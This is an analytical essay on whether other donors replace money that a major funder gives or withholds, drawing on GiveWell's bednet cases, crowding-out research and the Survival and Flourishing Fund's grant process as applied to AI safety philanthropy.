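The closest thing to a direct test is to check whether anyone else paid for projects that a donor considered but didn't fund. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) did this for five large bednet distributions.

| Distribution | Nets under discussion | Delay | Who filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
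| Nigeria, 2013 | 0.5–1.8 million | A couple of months | The World Bank, or the Global Fund and the President's Malaria Initiative |
| Senegal, 2013 | About 600,000 | About 6 months | The President's Malaria Initiative |
| Sierra Leone, 2013 | More than 3 million | 6–9 months | The Global Fund and several others |
| Togo, 2012 | 500,000 | At least 18 months | The Red Cross and the United Nations Foundation |
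| Cameroon, 2013 | 2–12 million | About 3 years | The Global Fund and the government (still only planned in June 2016) |

A replacement probability, p, doesn't mean much without a deadline. Other funders eventually took up all five, so p would be 100% with no time limit. It would be 60% if the money had to arrive within a year, and 20% if it had to arrive within three months.

The delays did harm. Sierra Leone's nets arrived during an Ebola outbreak. In Togo, areas with less malaria went without nets. Malaria cases rose in Cameroon in 2015, and an expert GiveWell consulted thought the likely cause was that old nets hadn't been replaced. GiveWell's *Would other organizations have funded AMF's bednet distributions if AMF hadn't?* estimates that a net lasts about 27 months on average. An eight-month delay is therefore equal to about 30% of a net's working life, and a three-year delay amounts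 to missing a whole distribution.

The formula can include this. If waiting for the other donor would destroy a fraction *d* of the work's value, then

effect of the gift = (1 − p)V + p(dV + u)

If d is 0.3 and u is 0.14V, a gift that another donor was certain to replace still achieves 0.44V. For an organization with a payroll, d can easily be 1, because if the staff leave before the second donor's check arrives, there is nothing left to fund. The second donor's money therefore has to arrive before the reserves run out.

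GiveWell concluded that AMF was not mainly displacing other money. When a reader asked what displacement would have looked like, its staff said that other funders would have stepped in fairly soon after AMF withdrew. That standard is sensible, and one of the five cases clearly meets it. But five cases are too few to estimate a probability precisely. Even in a random sample, three successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. These cases also weren't chosen at random. As GiveWell points out, whatever deterred AMF may have deterred other funders too, in which case they would replace a typical AMF distribution more readily than these five.

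The replacement money also came from different sources in the two countries. In Sierra Leone, the Global Fund took it from its other malaria work. In Senegal, the President's Malaria Initiative used savings from cheaper nets. The nets arrived late in both countries, but only Sierra Leone's clearly came at the expense of another malaria program.

A more recent case came from the US government's aid freeze in early 2025. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* (2025) describes about $3.2 million in grants to prepare chemoprevention campaigns in six African countries where the President's Malaria Initiative had been due to pay. GiveWell assumed in its model that the campaigns would not happen without its money. US funding then resumed in time for the campaigns in every country except Cameroon. The grants may still have been necessary, because they paid for planning, training and keeping staff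 on in the months before the campaigns, and without that work the American money might have arrived too late to be of much use.

GiveWell had also tried to make it easy for the original donor, the US government, to return. It mostly kept the same contractors, committed money only for the preparation period, and asked for unused funds back if US funding resumed. A replacement donor that promised five years of support might have given the US government a reason to stay away.

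Another method is to compare funded work with similar work that got no grant. A GiveWell grantee, Results for Development, helped Tanzania's government keep its health facilities stocked with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for childhood pneumonia. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), about half of facilities had it in 2017 and about 90% in 2022. The government had already wanted to improve the supply, so GiveWell also looked at stocks of diarrhea treatments, paracetamol, and a second antibiotic. Those rose too, but more slowly, which is some evidence that the grant made a difference. However, the government had asked for help with amoxicillin and might have given it priority without the grant, and GiveWell's staff said it was still hard to reach a confident conclusion.

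### Paying a fixed share

Sometimes the other donor has announced a rule for what it will fund, and p follows from that rule. GiveWell had to advise Good Ventures on how much of the funding gaps at GiveWell's top charities to fill, and its *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considers three policies.

Good Ventures could wait until individuals had made their December donations and then pay whatever the charities still needed. Every dollar from an individual would then save Good Ventures a dollar, so individuals who understood this would have little reason to give. It could match individual donations, which would encourage people to give but would let them determine how much Good Ventures spent. Or it could commit to paying a fixed share of the charities' funding gap regardless of what others gave, which GiveWell called *splitting*.

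GiveWell chose splitting, with a 50% share. It recommended $44.4 million, which was half of the needs it thought individuals would also want to fund and more than covered the $24.9 million it considered essential. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali called this a defensible solution, though not a common one. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, found it strange that a foundation planning to give away around $10 billion would leave such charities underfunded. GiveWell dropped the approach in 2016, and Good Ventures has since given to the top charities from a budget that doesn't depend on the size of their funding gaps.

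Splitting was meant to ensure that a dollar from an individual added a full dollar to a charity's income. It does so within a single year, but most of the benefit can disappear in later years if the charity still needs the unfilled part of its budget. Suppose Good Ventures pays half of whatever gap it finds each year, and an individual gives $100 after this year's payment. Next year's gap is $100 smaller, so Good Ventures gives $50 less. It gives $25 less the year after and $12.50 less the year after that, which leaves the charity with only $12.50 more than it would have had without the gift.

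In practice, some unmet needs expire. If a fraction *x* of them disappears each year and the large donor always pays half of what is left, the $100 gift meets $100 × 2x/(1 + x) of needs that would otherwise have gone unmet. That is about $18 if 10% of unmet needs expire each year, $40 if 25% do, and $67 if half do. The large donor can avoid the problem by paying half of only the *new* needs each year. Growth can also work in the individual's favor, because a young charity that gets more money early may hire more people, need a larger budget the next year, and attract a larger grant.

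A small donor therefore can't assume that its gift is safe from funging just because the main funder covers exactly half of a budget. Funging occurs if the main funder makes its next grant smaller because of the gift.

### Freed money that nobody spends

In the cases so far, the other donor spends the freed money on something. A foundation with billions in reserve may keep it, perhaps for decades. If the foundation eventually spends the money well, the small donor has only delayed the spending. But the money might never do any good, for instance if a catastrophe or technological upheaval makes philanthropy pointless before the foundation spends it.

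In a simple model, a large funder would certainly have paid for a project, so a small donor's gift leaves the funder with more money for equally good projects later. The funder spends its wealth at a steady pace and will run out in *T* years. If money stops being useful after *t* years, the funder will by then have spent *t*/*T* of what the gift freed, or all of it if *t* is greater than *T*. If the funder's money would last 20 years but money stops being useful after 10, the gift is worth half its face value.

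One version of the model used a guess at how quickly Open Philanthropy would spend its global health money and forecasts from the early 2020s of when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) would arrive. With those forecasts, which put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2039, small gifts to projects that Open Philanthropy would have funded were worth about 55% of face value. With earlier arrival dates, a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2030, they were worth about 35%.

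These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions that p is 1, that money is worthless once such AI arrives, and that the funder keeps spending at the same pace even as that date approaches. A real funder could speed up, as Coefficient is doing in AI safety. The faster the large funder spends, the less impact a small donor loses by saving it money.

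## Does a dominant donor drive other donors away?

An estimate of replacement probability, the chance that other donors would have paid, usually takes those donors as given. But a dominant donor may affect how many other donors there are. If Open Philanthropy's money kept people from funding AI safety, some groups depend on it partly because it drove the alternatives away. If its money instead attracted other donors, losing it would reduce the field's funding by more than the amount of its own grants.

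After a charity receives a grant, its other income may fall, which economists call *crowding out*, or rise, which they call *crowding in*. They have mostly studied government grants, so their results need some adjusting before they apply to foundation grants.

### Can one donor's gift cancel another's?

The best-known result, from Peter Warr in 1982 and from Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian in 1986, is that a government grant funded by taxing a charity's donors adds nothing to the charity's income. In their model, a donor cares only about how much money is left for their own spending and how much the charity receives from everyone together. Suppose the government taxes this donor $1,000 and gives the money to the charity. By giving $1,000 less, the donor can return both amounts to what they were before the tax. The donor does this because they preferred that combination to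 begin with.

A foundation's grant works a little differently because nobody has taxed the donor to pay for it. Suppose the donor would put 10 cents of any extra dollar of wealth into the charity. When a foundation gives the charity $1,000, the donor cuts the gift by $900 and spends that money on other things, so the charity gains $100. It gains even less if many donors think this way. With *n* similar donors, each of whom would put a fraction *a* of an extra dollar into the charity, each dollar from the foundation raises the charity's income by

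a / (a + n(1 − a))

With ten donors and *a* at 10%, a $1,000 grant leaves the charity about $11 better off.

The formula holds only while the other donors are giving something, since a gift can't fall below zero. In 2025 the other AI safety funders gave less than half as much as Coefficient, so even in this model they couldn't have offset most of its money. But the model also allows for donors who already give nothing. A survey of AI safety funders wouldn't include someone who considered AI safety, decided that Moskovitz was already funding it enough, and gave to malaria nets instead.

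Few economists now believe the pure version. In 1988 James Andreoni showed that it leads to extreme predictions, such as that redistributing income among donors would leave everyone's consumption unchanged. He proposed that people also get a *warm glow* from their own gift, which someone else's gift can't provide, so crowding out is only partial. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking object that "warm glow" has become a catch-all for different motives, including habit, reputation, social duty and guilt. These motives matter because a large donor who wants to be known for starting an institute may lose interest when somebody else starts it, while one who gives out of habit may give anyway.

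A big grant can also attract other donations. Suppose a lab needs $5 million to open and no single donor can pay that much. Each may hold back because the others haven't given, and then nobody gives. According to *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019), fundraisers for large projects get around this by collecting about 30% of the target from a handful of rich donors before they announce the campaign. A foundation's grant can provide this early money. Donors who know little about a charity can also take the grant as a sign that somebody has checked it.

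### What happens to a charity's other income?

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined earlier estimates and found that the answer depends heavily on the method. In laboratory experiments, volunteers divide a small sum between themselves and a common pot, and the experimenter puts some of their money into the pot as a "tax". On average, each dollar of tax reduces voluntary gifts by 64 cents (95% confidence interval 58 to 70 cents). In data on real donations, each dollar of government support is associated with a 6-cent increase in donations. About two-thirds of all estimates are negative and one-third positive. A second meta-analysis, *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, found almost no correlation between government grants and donations.

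Laboratory experiments may exaggerate crowding out. They involve only a few volunteers, who know exactly how much the "government" has given, whereas real donors know very little about a charity's public funding. AI safety is closer to these experiments than most charity is, because it has about a dozen significant funders, many of whom talk to each other, and Coefficient publishes many of its grants.

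The estimate from real donations may instead be too low. After a hurricane, both the government and private donors give more to the Red Cross, so grants and gifts rise together even if the grants discourage some donors. Abigail Payne tried to remove this bias by using differences in grants that came from changes in each state's overall transfers to individuals. This raised her estimate of crowding out from zero to about 50%.

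Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied a larger set of American charities, using tax returns from 8,062 of them between 1985 and 2002. Most worked in social services, housing and similar fields. For each extra $1,000 in government grants, donors gave $45 more of their own accord, but the charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost them $772 in donations. Donations therefore fell by $727 overall, or about 73% of the grant. The average charity still gained $410, counting what it saved on fundraising.

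So giving fell because the charities had stopped asking, not because donors had been put off. Andreoni attributes this to how most charities budget. They set a target for the year and more or less stop raising money when they reach it, even if another dollar of fundraising would bring in several more. Managers regard fundraising as a necessary evil, and rating agencies mark charities down for spending a lot on it.

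These figures depend on the sample. When Andreoni and Payne varied which charities they included, the share of crowding out due to donors' own reactions ranged from slightly below zero to 30%. They also excluded charities that had never reported any fundraising, since those had none to cut, so the estimate doesn't cover a small research group that has always relied on two grant applications a year.

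Still, a dominant donor in AI safety could leave a group without other funders by reducing its incentive to look for them. A director with a two-year grant that covers the whole budget has little reason to meet other foundations. When the grant ends, the group has no relationships with other donors, and people may conclude that nobody else would fund it. In the United States and Canada, charities respond to a loss of government money by raising more elsewhere. But de Wit and colleagues also describe a German study in which charities that lost government funding had growing difficulty raising money at all. A group that has neglected fundraising for years may not recover the skill in time.

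### British charities that won and lost a grant

The studies above compare charities whose grants rose and fell for many reasons. A cleaner comparison is between charities that won a grant and charities that applied for the same grant but didn't get it. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) makes this comparison using grants from the British National Lottery, which sets aside part of its ticket money for good causes. The study followed the incomes of charities behind 5,071 applications, decided between 2002 and early 2006. About 61% of the applications succeeded, and the median award was about £139,000.

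Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, and then a committee decided which to fund. Scores influenced the decisions, but committees often funded one application and rejected a higher-scoring one at the same meeting. The closest comparison uses only applications in the range of scores where some were funded and others rejected. The incomes of funded and rejected charities had followed similar paths before the decision, which makes it less likely that committees were picking charities whose incomes were already rising.

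Winners' incomes afterward were just over 20% higher than if they had followed the losers' path. The gain was around 50% for charities with incomes between £10,000 and £100,000 a year, but there was no clear effect for those above £1 million, whose grants were small relative to their budgets. The table shows how much total income, including the grant, rose for each £1 awarded. A figure of £1 means that income from other sources did not change, less than £1 means crowding out, and more than £1 means crowding in.

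| Charity's annual income | Applications compared | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000–£100,000 | All | £0.88 | £1.01 |
| £10,000–£100,000 | Similar scores at the same meeting | £0.87 | £0.97 |
| £100,000–£1 million | All | £0.93 | £1.64 |
| £100,000–£1 million | Similar scores at the same meeting | £0.48 | £1.11 |

The £1.64 looks like crowding in, but the evidence is weak, and most of the effect disappears in the closer comparison. That comparison also shows substantial crowding out over the first three years, followed by a recovery. The results for the smaller charities are steadier, staying near £1.

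If the losers had found the same money elsewhere, their incomes would have kept up with the winners', and the figure would be well below £1. For small charities it is about £1 after five years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly £0.71 to £1.30. The simplest reading is that other funders replaced little of the money that the lottery refused to give. Alternatively, winners might have attracted extra gifts while losers found partial replacements, and the two effects would cancel out. But these charities were asking for a lot. The median grant to a small charity was more than twice the charity's annual income, though it could be spread over three years.

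Most of the unsuccessful applicants survived. Four years after the decision, the charity register had income figures for 82% of them and 86% of the successful applicants. Andreoni and colleagues treated a lasting gap in a charity's figures as a sign that it had closed. By that measure, successful applicants were about 27% less likely to close at any given time, after adjusting for differences between applicants. Without the adjustment, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

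This finding is only a limited guide for a director of an AI safety group. Most applicants wanted money for a new project, such as a volunteer bureau, and a charity that is turned down can carry on as before. It may not look for another funder, which the paper gives as one reason for finding so little crowding out. A lab that loses the grant that pays its salaries will look much harder for a replacement, and has more to lose if it doesn't find one.

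### Donors who know the field and donors who don't

Whether a grant attracts a donor seems to depend on what the donor already knows. In *Crowding Oot*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) used the unusually detailed returns of over 13,000 Canadian charities, which separate gifts from individuals, income from events such as galas, and money from foundations and other charities. Each dollar of government grants displaced 83 to 98 cents of private income, again mostly because charities cut back on fundraising. With fundraising held constant, individuals gave more when a charity won a grant, but foundations and other charities gave less, which accounted for about a third of the total crowding out.

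Andreoni and Payne's explanation is that individuals know the least about a charity's quality, so they learn something about it from a grant. A foundation has already read the charity's accounts, so it mainly takes the grant as a sign that the charity needs the foundation's money less.

Few studies examine how foundations' grants affect other donors. One, *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?*, matched Canadian social welfare and community charities with the foundations that funded them, and found that an extra dollar from foundations brought in three dollars of private giving on average. This effect is surprisingly large, but it should not be applied directly to AI safety, because it concerns private donors to social charities, many of whom would have had no other way to judge those charities. Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and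 Government Grants*, proposed the same mechanism, in which a grant signals a charity's quality to other donors. This signal should be strongest for young charities that few people have heard of.

Crowding in and crowding out can also happen at the same time. *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations* (2023) found that grants from the US National Science Foundation increased the number of gifts to universities but reduced their average size. Other federal research grants showed neither effect.

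In AI safety, this suggests that an Open Philanthropy grant would reassure a software engineer with $20,000 to give, but would lead a recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund to ask whether the group still needed money. Many more people are in the engineer's position, but the recommender's reaction affects more money, because a few well-informed funders supply most of the funding that doesn't come from Good Ventures.

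The totals for the field don't show which effect is larger. By Manifund's figures, the other funders' giving was due to grow more than fivefold between 2025 and 2026, or nearly fourfold excluding the OpenAI Foundation, so Coefficient clearly didn't drive them all away. But AI advanced very fast in those years, and the worry this caused could have increased giving by itself, so the figures don't show that Coefficient attracted other funders either.

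### The dispute over SFF and Lightspeed Grants

When Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it was leaving several areas, Alexander Berger wrote that "such a high degree of reliance on one funder" was a structural risk. He wanted more donors partly for stability and partly because being disproportionately large took up Good Ventures' time and energy. He said Open Philanthropy had not recruited more donors sooner because its staff had concentrated on finding enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and had planned to work for other donors afterward.

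Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied with a harsher account. He had spent years on projects meant to widen the pool of donors, first SFF and then Lightspeed Grants, which let new donors give alongside Tallinn. He said Open Philanthropy declined to fund this work, repeatedly discouraged him from pursuing it, and was "largely responsible" for how centralized funding had become.

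Another participant was puzzled by this, because Tallinn already wanted to give away large sums and SFF and Lightspeed helped him do it, which made him the natural person to fund them. If Open Philanthropy had contributed, it would have been giving its own money to other grantmakers, which doesn't create an independent donor.

Habryka answered that he had asked for money to build and run Lightspeed, not for money to give away. Lightspeed was supposed to bring in donors beyond Tallinn. After six months of delays, he said, Open Philanthropy told him that it wouldn't fund any Lightcone project except LessWrong, without having asked what Lightspeed would cost. That was a large part of why he stopped substantial work on Lightspeed. He conceded that leaving these projects to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision". He thought the discouragement had done more harm than the refusal, but he had encountered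 it mostly in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them, so others can't easily check it.

A participant whom the others addressed as Moskovitz largely agreed with Habryka's general point, saying that having Good Ventures as the sole funder had hindered diversification. He apologized if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for lost time. Part of the explanation was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become another very large donor before it collapsed in 2022. While FTX was giving, the field had seemed on its way to having several big funders.

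Those admissions strongly suggest that Open Philanthropy could have done more to bring in other donors, but they don't show that Lightspeed would have brought any in. Lightspeed would have increased the field's funding only if it had persuaded people who weren't already giving to start, and it stopped before anyone could find out whether it would. If Tallinn could also have paid the full development costs, the work ended because both donors refused, and either could have prevented that.

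The two also disagreed about what had attracted the existing donors. Habryka thought that much of the money from Tallinn and from the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb came from their interest in unusual ideas and the organizations that pursued them, some of which Open Philanthropy had supported. He thought that dropping that work would make such people less likely to give. The commenter addressed as Moskovitz found it implausible that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. This commenter had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as its range of causes grew, and thought that a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. Both could be right, because a grant for research on the welfare of digital minds, for example, might attract donors like Buterin and put off more conventional ones.

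Someone in the discussion suggested that Good Ventures could give large endowments to independent grantmakers. The person posting from the account replied that they had once proposed this themselves, but their team had called it naive because critics would still hold Good Ventures responsible for whatever the grantmakers funded. So a dominant donor that worries about its reputation can't easily use its own money to create an independent funder.

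### Bringing in other donors

By October 2025 Open Philanthropy, soon to be renamed Coefficient Giving, was openly recruiting other donors. It said its partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors with significant AI safety giving, and it invited anyone with at least $250,000 a year to give to get in touch. It offers such donors a tailored portfolio of grants, assessments of other proposals, and introductions to experts and pooled funds. This can save a new donor a year or more of learning the field. These services plausibly crowd in other donors, although some of the donors it advises would presumably have given anyway, perhaps through another adviser.

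It also makes the number of donors a less reliable guide to how many independent opinions the field has. If all 20 follow Coefficient's advice, a group that Coefficient's staff dislike has little more chance of funding than it had with one donor. Coefficient Giving recognizes the problem. It admits that it was slow to see how much AI progress had raised the value of technical safety research, and says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work. In this case, another funder partly filled the gap that the dominant donor had left. That fund and Longview Philanthropy both advise donors independently.

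The gap a dominant donor leaves for others may not last. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's staff were interested in research on whether AI systems could have moral standing, but Good Ventures didn't want to fund it. By October 2025 Good Ventures had changed its mind, and it was also willing to consider more grants to right-of-center AI policy groups. From then on, the money of a donor who had stepped in to fill the gap might have replaced Good Ventures' money instead of adding to it.

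Donors can also stay away from groups that never received any of a dominant donor's money, because they assume those groups are well funded. When effective altruism's funding grew quickly in the early 2020s, someone running a small organization complained that prospective donors assumed everything in the movement was fully funded. This mistake hurt groups without Open Philanthropy's support but not those with it, since many of them were fully funded.

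### Limits on one donor's share

Funders worry about reliance on one donor, as do the grantees that limit Good Ventures' share of their budgets. The British lottery fund's assessors had a checklist that included whether an applicant relied heavily on one source of income, and the fund required charities with incomes above £5 million to find at least a quarter of a project's cost elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-center policy groups benefit from recognizably right-of-center funders, and groups working on European policy from recognizably European ones. For such groups, another million dollars from Good Ventures can't replace a million from someone else. This is one reason Coefficient usually advises donors on their separate giving instead of pooling their money.

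A 50% limit lets each outside dollar unlock one from Good Ventures. More generally, if a group lets one donor supply at most a share *s* of its budget, and everybody else gives a total of *O*, that donor can give at most

s / (1 − s) × O

If a funder limits itself to 40% of a grantee's funding, each dollar from other donors lets it give up to 67 cents. With a 25% limit, it can give up to 33 cents. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors, and SFF makes matching pledges.

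An outside gift unlocks more money from Good Ventures only if Good Ventures wants to give more than the limit allows. If it is already giving as much as it wants to, an outside gift may lead it to give less. Even when the limit binds, Good Ventures would otherwise have spent the unlocked dollar on something else. If a dollar achieves V at the group and u elsewhere, an outside dollar under a 50% limit achieves V directly and moves another dollar from u to V, for a total of 2V − u. The outside dollar therefore does one and a half times its usual good if the group is twice as good as the alternative, but the match adds nothing if the two are equally good.

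A limit makes the group's director keep fundraising. Andreoni and Payne thought governments might achieve roughly the same effect by requiring charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. If most crowding out happens because charities stop fundraising, a limit should prevent a good deal of it.

Two groups with the same limit can still depend on Good Ventures to very different degrees. Suppose a think tank and a training program each have a 40% limit and a $5 million budget, of which Good Ventures pays $2 million. The think tank's other donors found it on their own and would gladly give more. Most of the training program's other donors came on Coefficient's advice, some to claim a match. If Coefficient lost confidence in both groups, the think tank would keep at least $3 million, while the training program might lose nearly all its funding.

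A lab with no limit, by contrast, may get 90% of its money from Good Ventures only because its director stopped looking for other donors once the budget was full. Some of those donors might give if asked. In that case, the lab would depend on Good Ventures only until the director asked them.

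## Could Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have paid instead?

A director looking for other donors would probably try Jaan Tallinn early on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which handles much of Tallinn's giving, has its own evaluators, so a group that Open Philanthropy's staff disliked could still get money there. SFF had enough money to rescue most small and medium-sized groups individually, but never enough to rescue many of them at once.

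### How SFF chooses

SFF uses the *S-process*, short for "Simulation Process". Its recommenders state how much good another dollar would do at each applicant. In 2021 they did this with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value fell in between. Tallinn, as the funder, states in a similar way how far to trust each recommender with more money.

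A program then hands out the money in small steps. In the 2021 version, it took the recommenders in turn, each time assigning $1,000 to the applicant that recommender valued most at that point. As an applicant's total grows, another dollar to it becomes less valuable, until a different applicant ranks higher.

Under the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get an applicant funded. Suppose three recommenders control $400,000 each. One of them values a dollar to a small theory lab at 9, and the other two value it at 0. All three value a dollar to a training program at 5. The lab could use $400,000 and the program $1.2 million. A committee that ranked applicants by average score would rate the lab at 3 and spend everything on the program. Under the S-process, the enthusiast gives the lab $400,000 and the other two give the program $800,000.

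The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms that the system favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about. The round had twelve recommenders, with six in the main track and three each in tracks about freedom and fairness. Of the 88 recommendations, 30 got all their money from one track. PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligence in biological and social systems, got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track's three recommenders. Ovelle Bio, a fertility startup, got $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the decision.

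Applicants with wide but mild support can also do well, because SFF added a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. It directed $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to FAR AI, a technical safety research group. PIBBSS got nothing from it.

This makes SFF a better backup than a committee with the same people and money. Suppose each of twelve evaluators has an independent 10% chance of loving a given group. The chance that at least one does is 72%, while the chance that a majority do is about 1 in 20,000. Real recommenders talk to each other and know many of the same people, so their opinions aren't independent and the 72% is too high. The recommenders also change from round to round, so a group that had a strong supporter last year may not have one this year.

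An enthusiastic recommender also needs enough money to fund the grant. In 2025 each recommender directed an average of about $4.7 million on the Freedom Track, about $2.5 million on the main track, and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. The largest recommendation was $2.0 million, to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. A lab that needed $10 million would have had to win over several recommenders, or persuade Tallinn to pay outside the process, as the rules allow.

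### Do the evaluators allow for Open Philanthropy's money?

Recommenders should account for other donors' plans, because the value of another dollar depends on what the applicant already has. If Open Philanthropy will pay $4.5 million of a $5 million budget, SFF's first dollar pays for whatever the group would have cut first. None of the three numbers in the 2021 version recorded other donors' plans, so recommenders had to factor those plans into their curves. Todd evidently thought about this as a recommender, having estimated how much harder things were for groups that Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

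They may not do it well. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organization can use. Mowshowitz (2026), a recommender in SFF's latest round, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the round had over 200 applications and that recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application before any meetings. Mowshowitz spent longer and still felt very short of time. Many recommenders are therefore probably guessing how much Open Philanthropy will pay.

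If SFF takes any account of Open Philanthropy's funding when it sets its grants, those grants understate what it would pay in Open Philanthropy's absence. SFF gave MATS $289,000 in 2025. That may have been all SFF thought it was worth adding to a program with other funding, and it is weak evidence of what SFF would have paid to keep MATS from closing.

A made-up example shows how far the two amounts can differ. Suppose a group can use $5 million, with the first dollar worth 10 units of good and the value falling steadily to zero at $5 million. SFF has $35 million, and its other applicants together can use $50 million, with the value of a dollar to them also falling steadily from 10 to zero. If SFF spends all its money on them, another dollar to them would be worth 3. While Open Philanthropy pays $4.5 million of the group's budget, SFF's first dollar to the group would be worth only 1, so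 SFF gives the group nothing.

| Groups Open Philanthropy drops | Value of SFF's last dollar | SFF's grant to each dropped group | Left for SFF's other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | $0 | $35 million |
| One | 3.6 | $3.2 million | $31.8 million |
| Ten, each like this one | 6.5 | $1.75 million | $17.5 million |

SFF would have replaced most of the lost money if the group had been dropped alone, even though the first row by itself might suggest that SFF had no interest in the group. If ten groups had been dropped together, each would have had to operate on about a third of its budget, and SFF's other applicants would have lost half of their money.

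### How much could Tallinn have given?

SFF's yearly funding rose from only $1.9 million in 2019 to $31.7 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that collects data on the field. SFF reports that its second 2023 round came to $21.29 million, and $9.62 million of that went through Lightspeed Grants, the project Habryka later scaled back.

Tallinn also gives outside SFF. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge whose minimum depended on the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 the minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of $2,100, or $42 million. His donations that year paid for $51 million of grants. He has continued to give since the pledge ended.

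Budgets announced in advance are a poor guide to what Tallinn will pay. Early in 2025, he had pledged at least $10 million to that year's round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $10–20 million, but it recommended $34.33 million. For 2026, SFF planned $14–28 million for the three tracks of its main round but recommended $63 million. Subtracting Moskovitz's $29 million leaves about $34 million for Tallinn, more than the top of the planned range. If good applicants appeared unexpectedly, for example because they had just lost their main funder, Tallinn might therefore give more in total, so that their grants wouldn't come entirely at other applicants' expense.

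But Tallinn contributed about the same amount in both years, and all the growth in SFF's main round came from Moskovitz. So although SFF became a much larger funder in 2026, it could not have replaced any more of Moskovitz's money than before.

| Year | Tallinn | Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient) on AI safety | Tallinn's amount as a share of Open Philanthropy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $51 million, all grants | $168 million | 30% |
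| 2025 | $34 million, SFF round | $351 million | 10% |
| 2026 | $34 million, his part of SFF's main round | About $1 billion (expected) | 3% |

The table exaggerates the fall from 2024 to 2025 because the 2024 figure includes everything Tallinn gave, while the other two cover one round each. About $29 million of the 2025 round went to AI, and most of the rest went to biosecurity and a mix of other causes. Coefficient's totals for 2024 and 2025 also cover less spending than Manifund's $1 billion projection for 2026. These differences don't change the overall pattern, in which Tallinn kept giving tens of millions of dollars a year while Open Philanthropy's spending went from under $200 million to a planned $1 billion.

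If a group had lost $1 million a year from Coefficient in 2025, SFF could have replaced it with 3% of its round. Replacing $5 million would have taken 15%, which is a lot for one group but possible if several recommenders strongly favored it. Redwood Research is an exception, because replacing its Coefficient money would have used up the entire round. To replace all $351 million from Coefficient, Tallinn would have had to fund ten rounds in one year. Even if he had doubled the round and given every dollar to Coefficient's former grantees, they would still have lost four-fifths of that money.

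SFF has also had more money to spare in some years than in others. In a 2021 round that gave away $9.6 million, every recommender would have returned a substantial part of the money if they had controlled all of it, because they couldn't find enough worth funding. In 2023, by contrast, Lightspeed Grants received about 600 requests for a total of $150 million, roughly fifteen times what it gave out, and one of its evaluators had found $15–20 million of grants that met the usual standard. In 2026 Mowshowitz would have been happy to see "vastly more money" go to the groups on his list than the round could provide. A group that lost its main donor in 2021 was therefore more likely to find SFF with money to spare than one that lost its donor in 2023 or 2026, even though SFF was much smaller in 2021.

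The reason for Open Philanthropy's absence matters too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's fortune and that of Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, both depend heavily on AI. If so, Tallinn is a reasonable backup for a group that Moskovitz has lost interest in, but a bad one for a group that loses Moskovitz's money because AI shares have crashed. A commenter on Chen's draft thought this might not matter much, since safety funding would also be less urgent after a crash, but the group would still have salaries to pay.

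### Could the money have arrived in time?

The S-process may be too slow for a group with little money in reserve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that a round takes six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on April 22, with decisions due in September and payment by the end of the year. A group that learned in May that Open Philanthropy wouldn't renew its grant would have had to wait for the next round.

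SFF does have a faster option, called *speculation grants*. It gives trusted people, whom it calls speculators, budgets for small advance grants, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. An applicant normally needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the main round. In 2025, more than half of the speculation grants in the published table were for $40,000 or less, which would pay one researcher for a few months. A few were much larger, including $520,000 for the Secure AI Project, so a fast rescue was possible if a speculator with a large enough budget cared about the group.

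### Money that depends on other donors

In 2025 SFF began offering *matching pledges*, under which Tallinn promises to match outside donations up to a limit. Recipients chose how much he would give for each outside dollar, from $0.25 to $4. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million, or 28%, depended on outside donations. Applicants had a reason to accept a pledge because the algorithm gave those who did a boost that took account of the outside money they would have to raise.

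Some of the conditions were demanding. FAR AI chose a rate of 0.25, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million elsewhere to collect its full $719,000. The announcement lists 29 pledges worth $8.83 million, and the recipients needed about $15.4 million from other donors to collect all of it.

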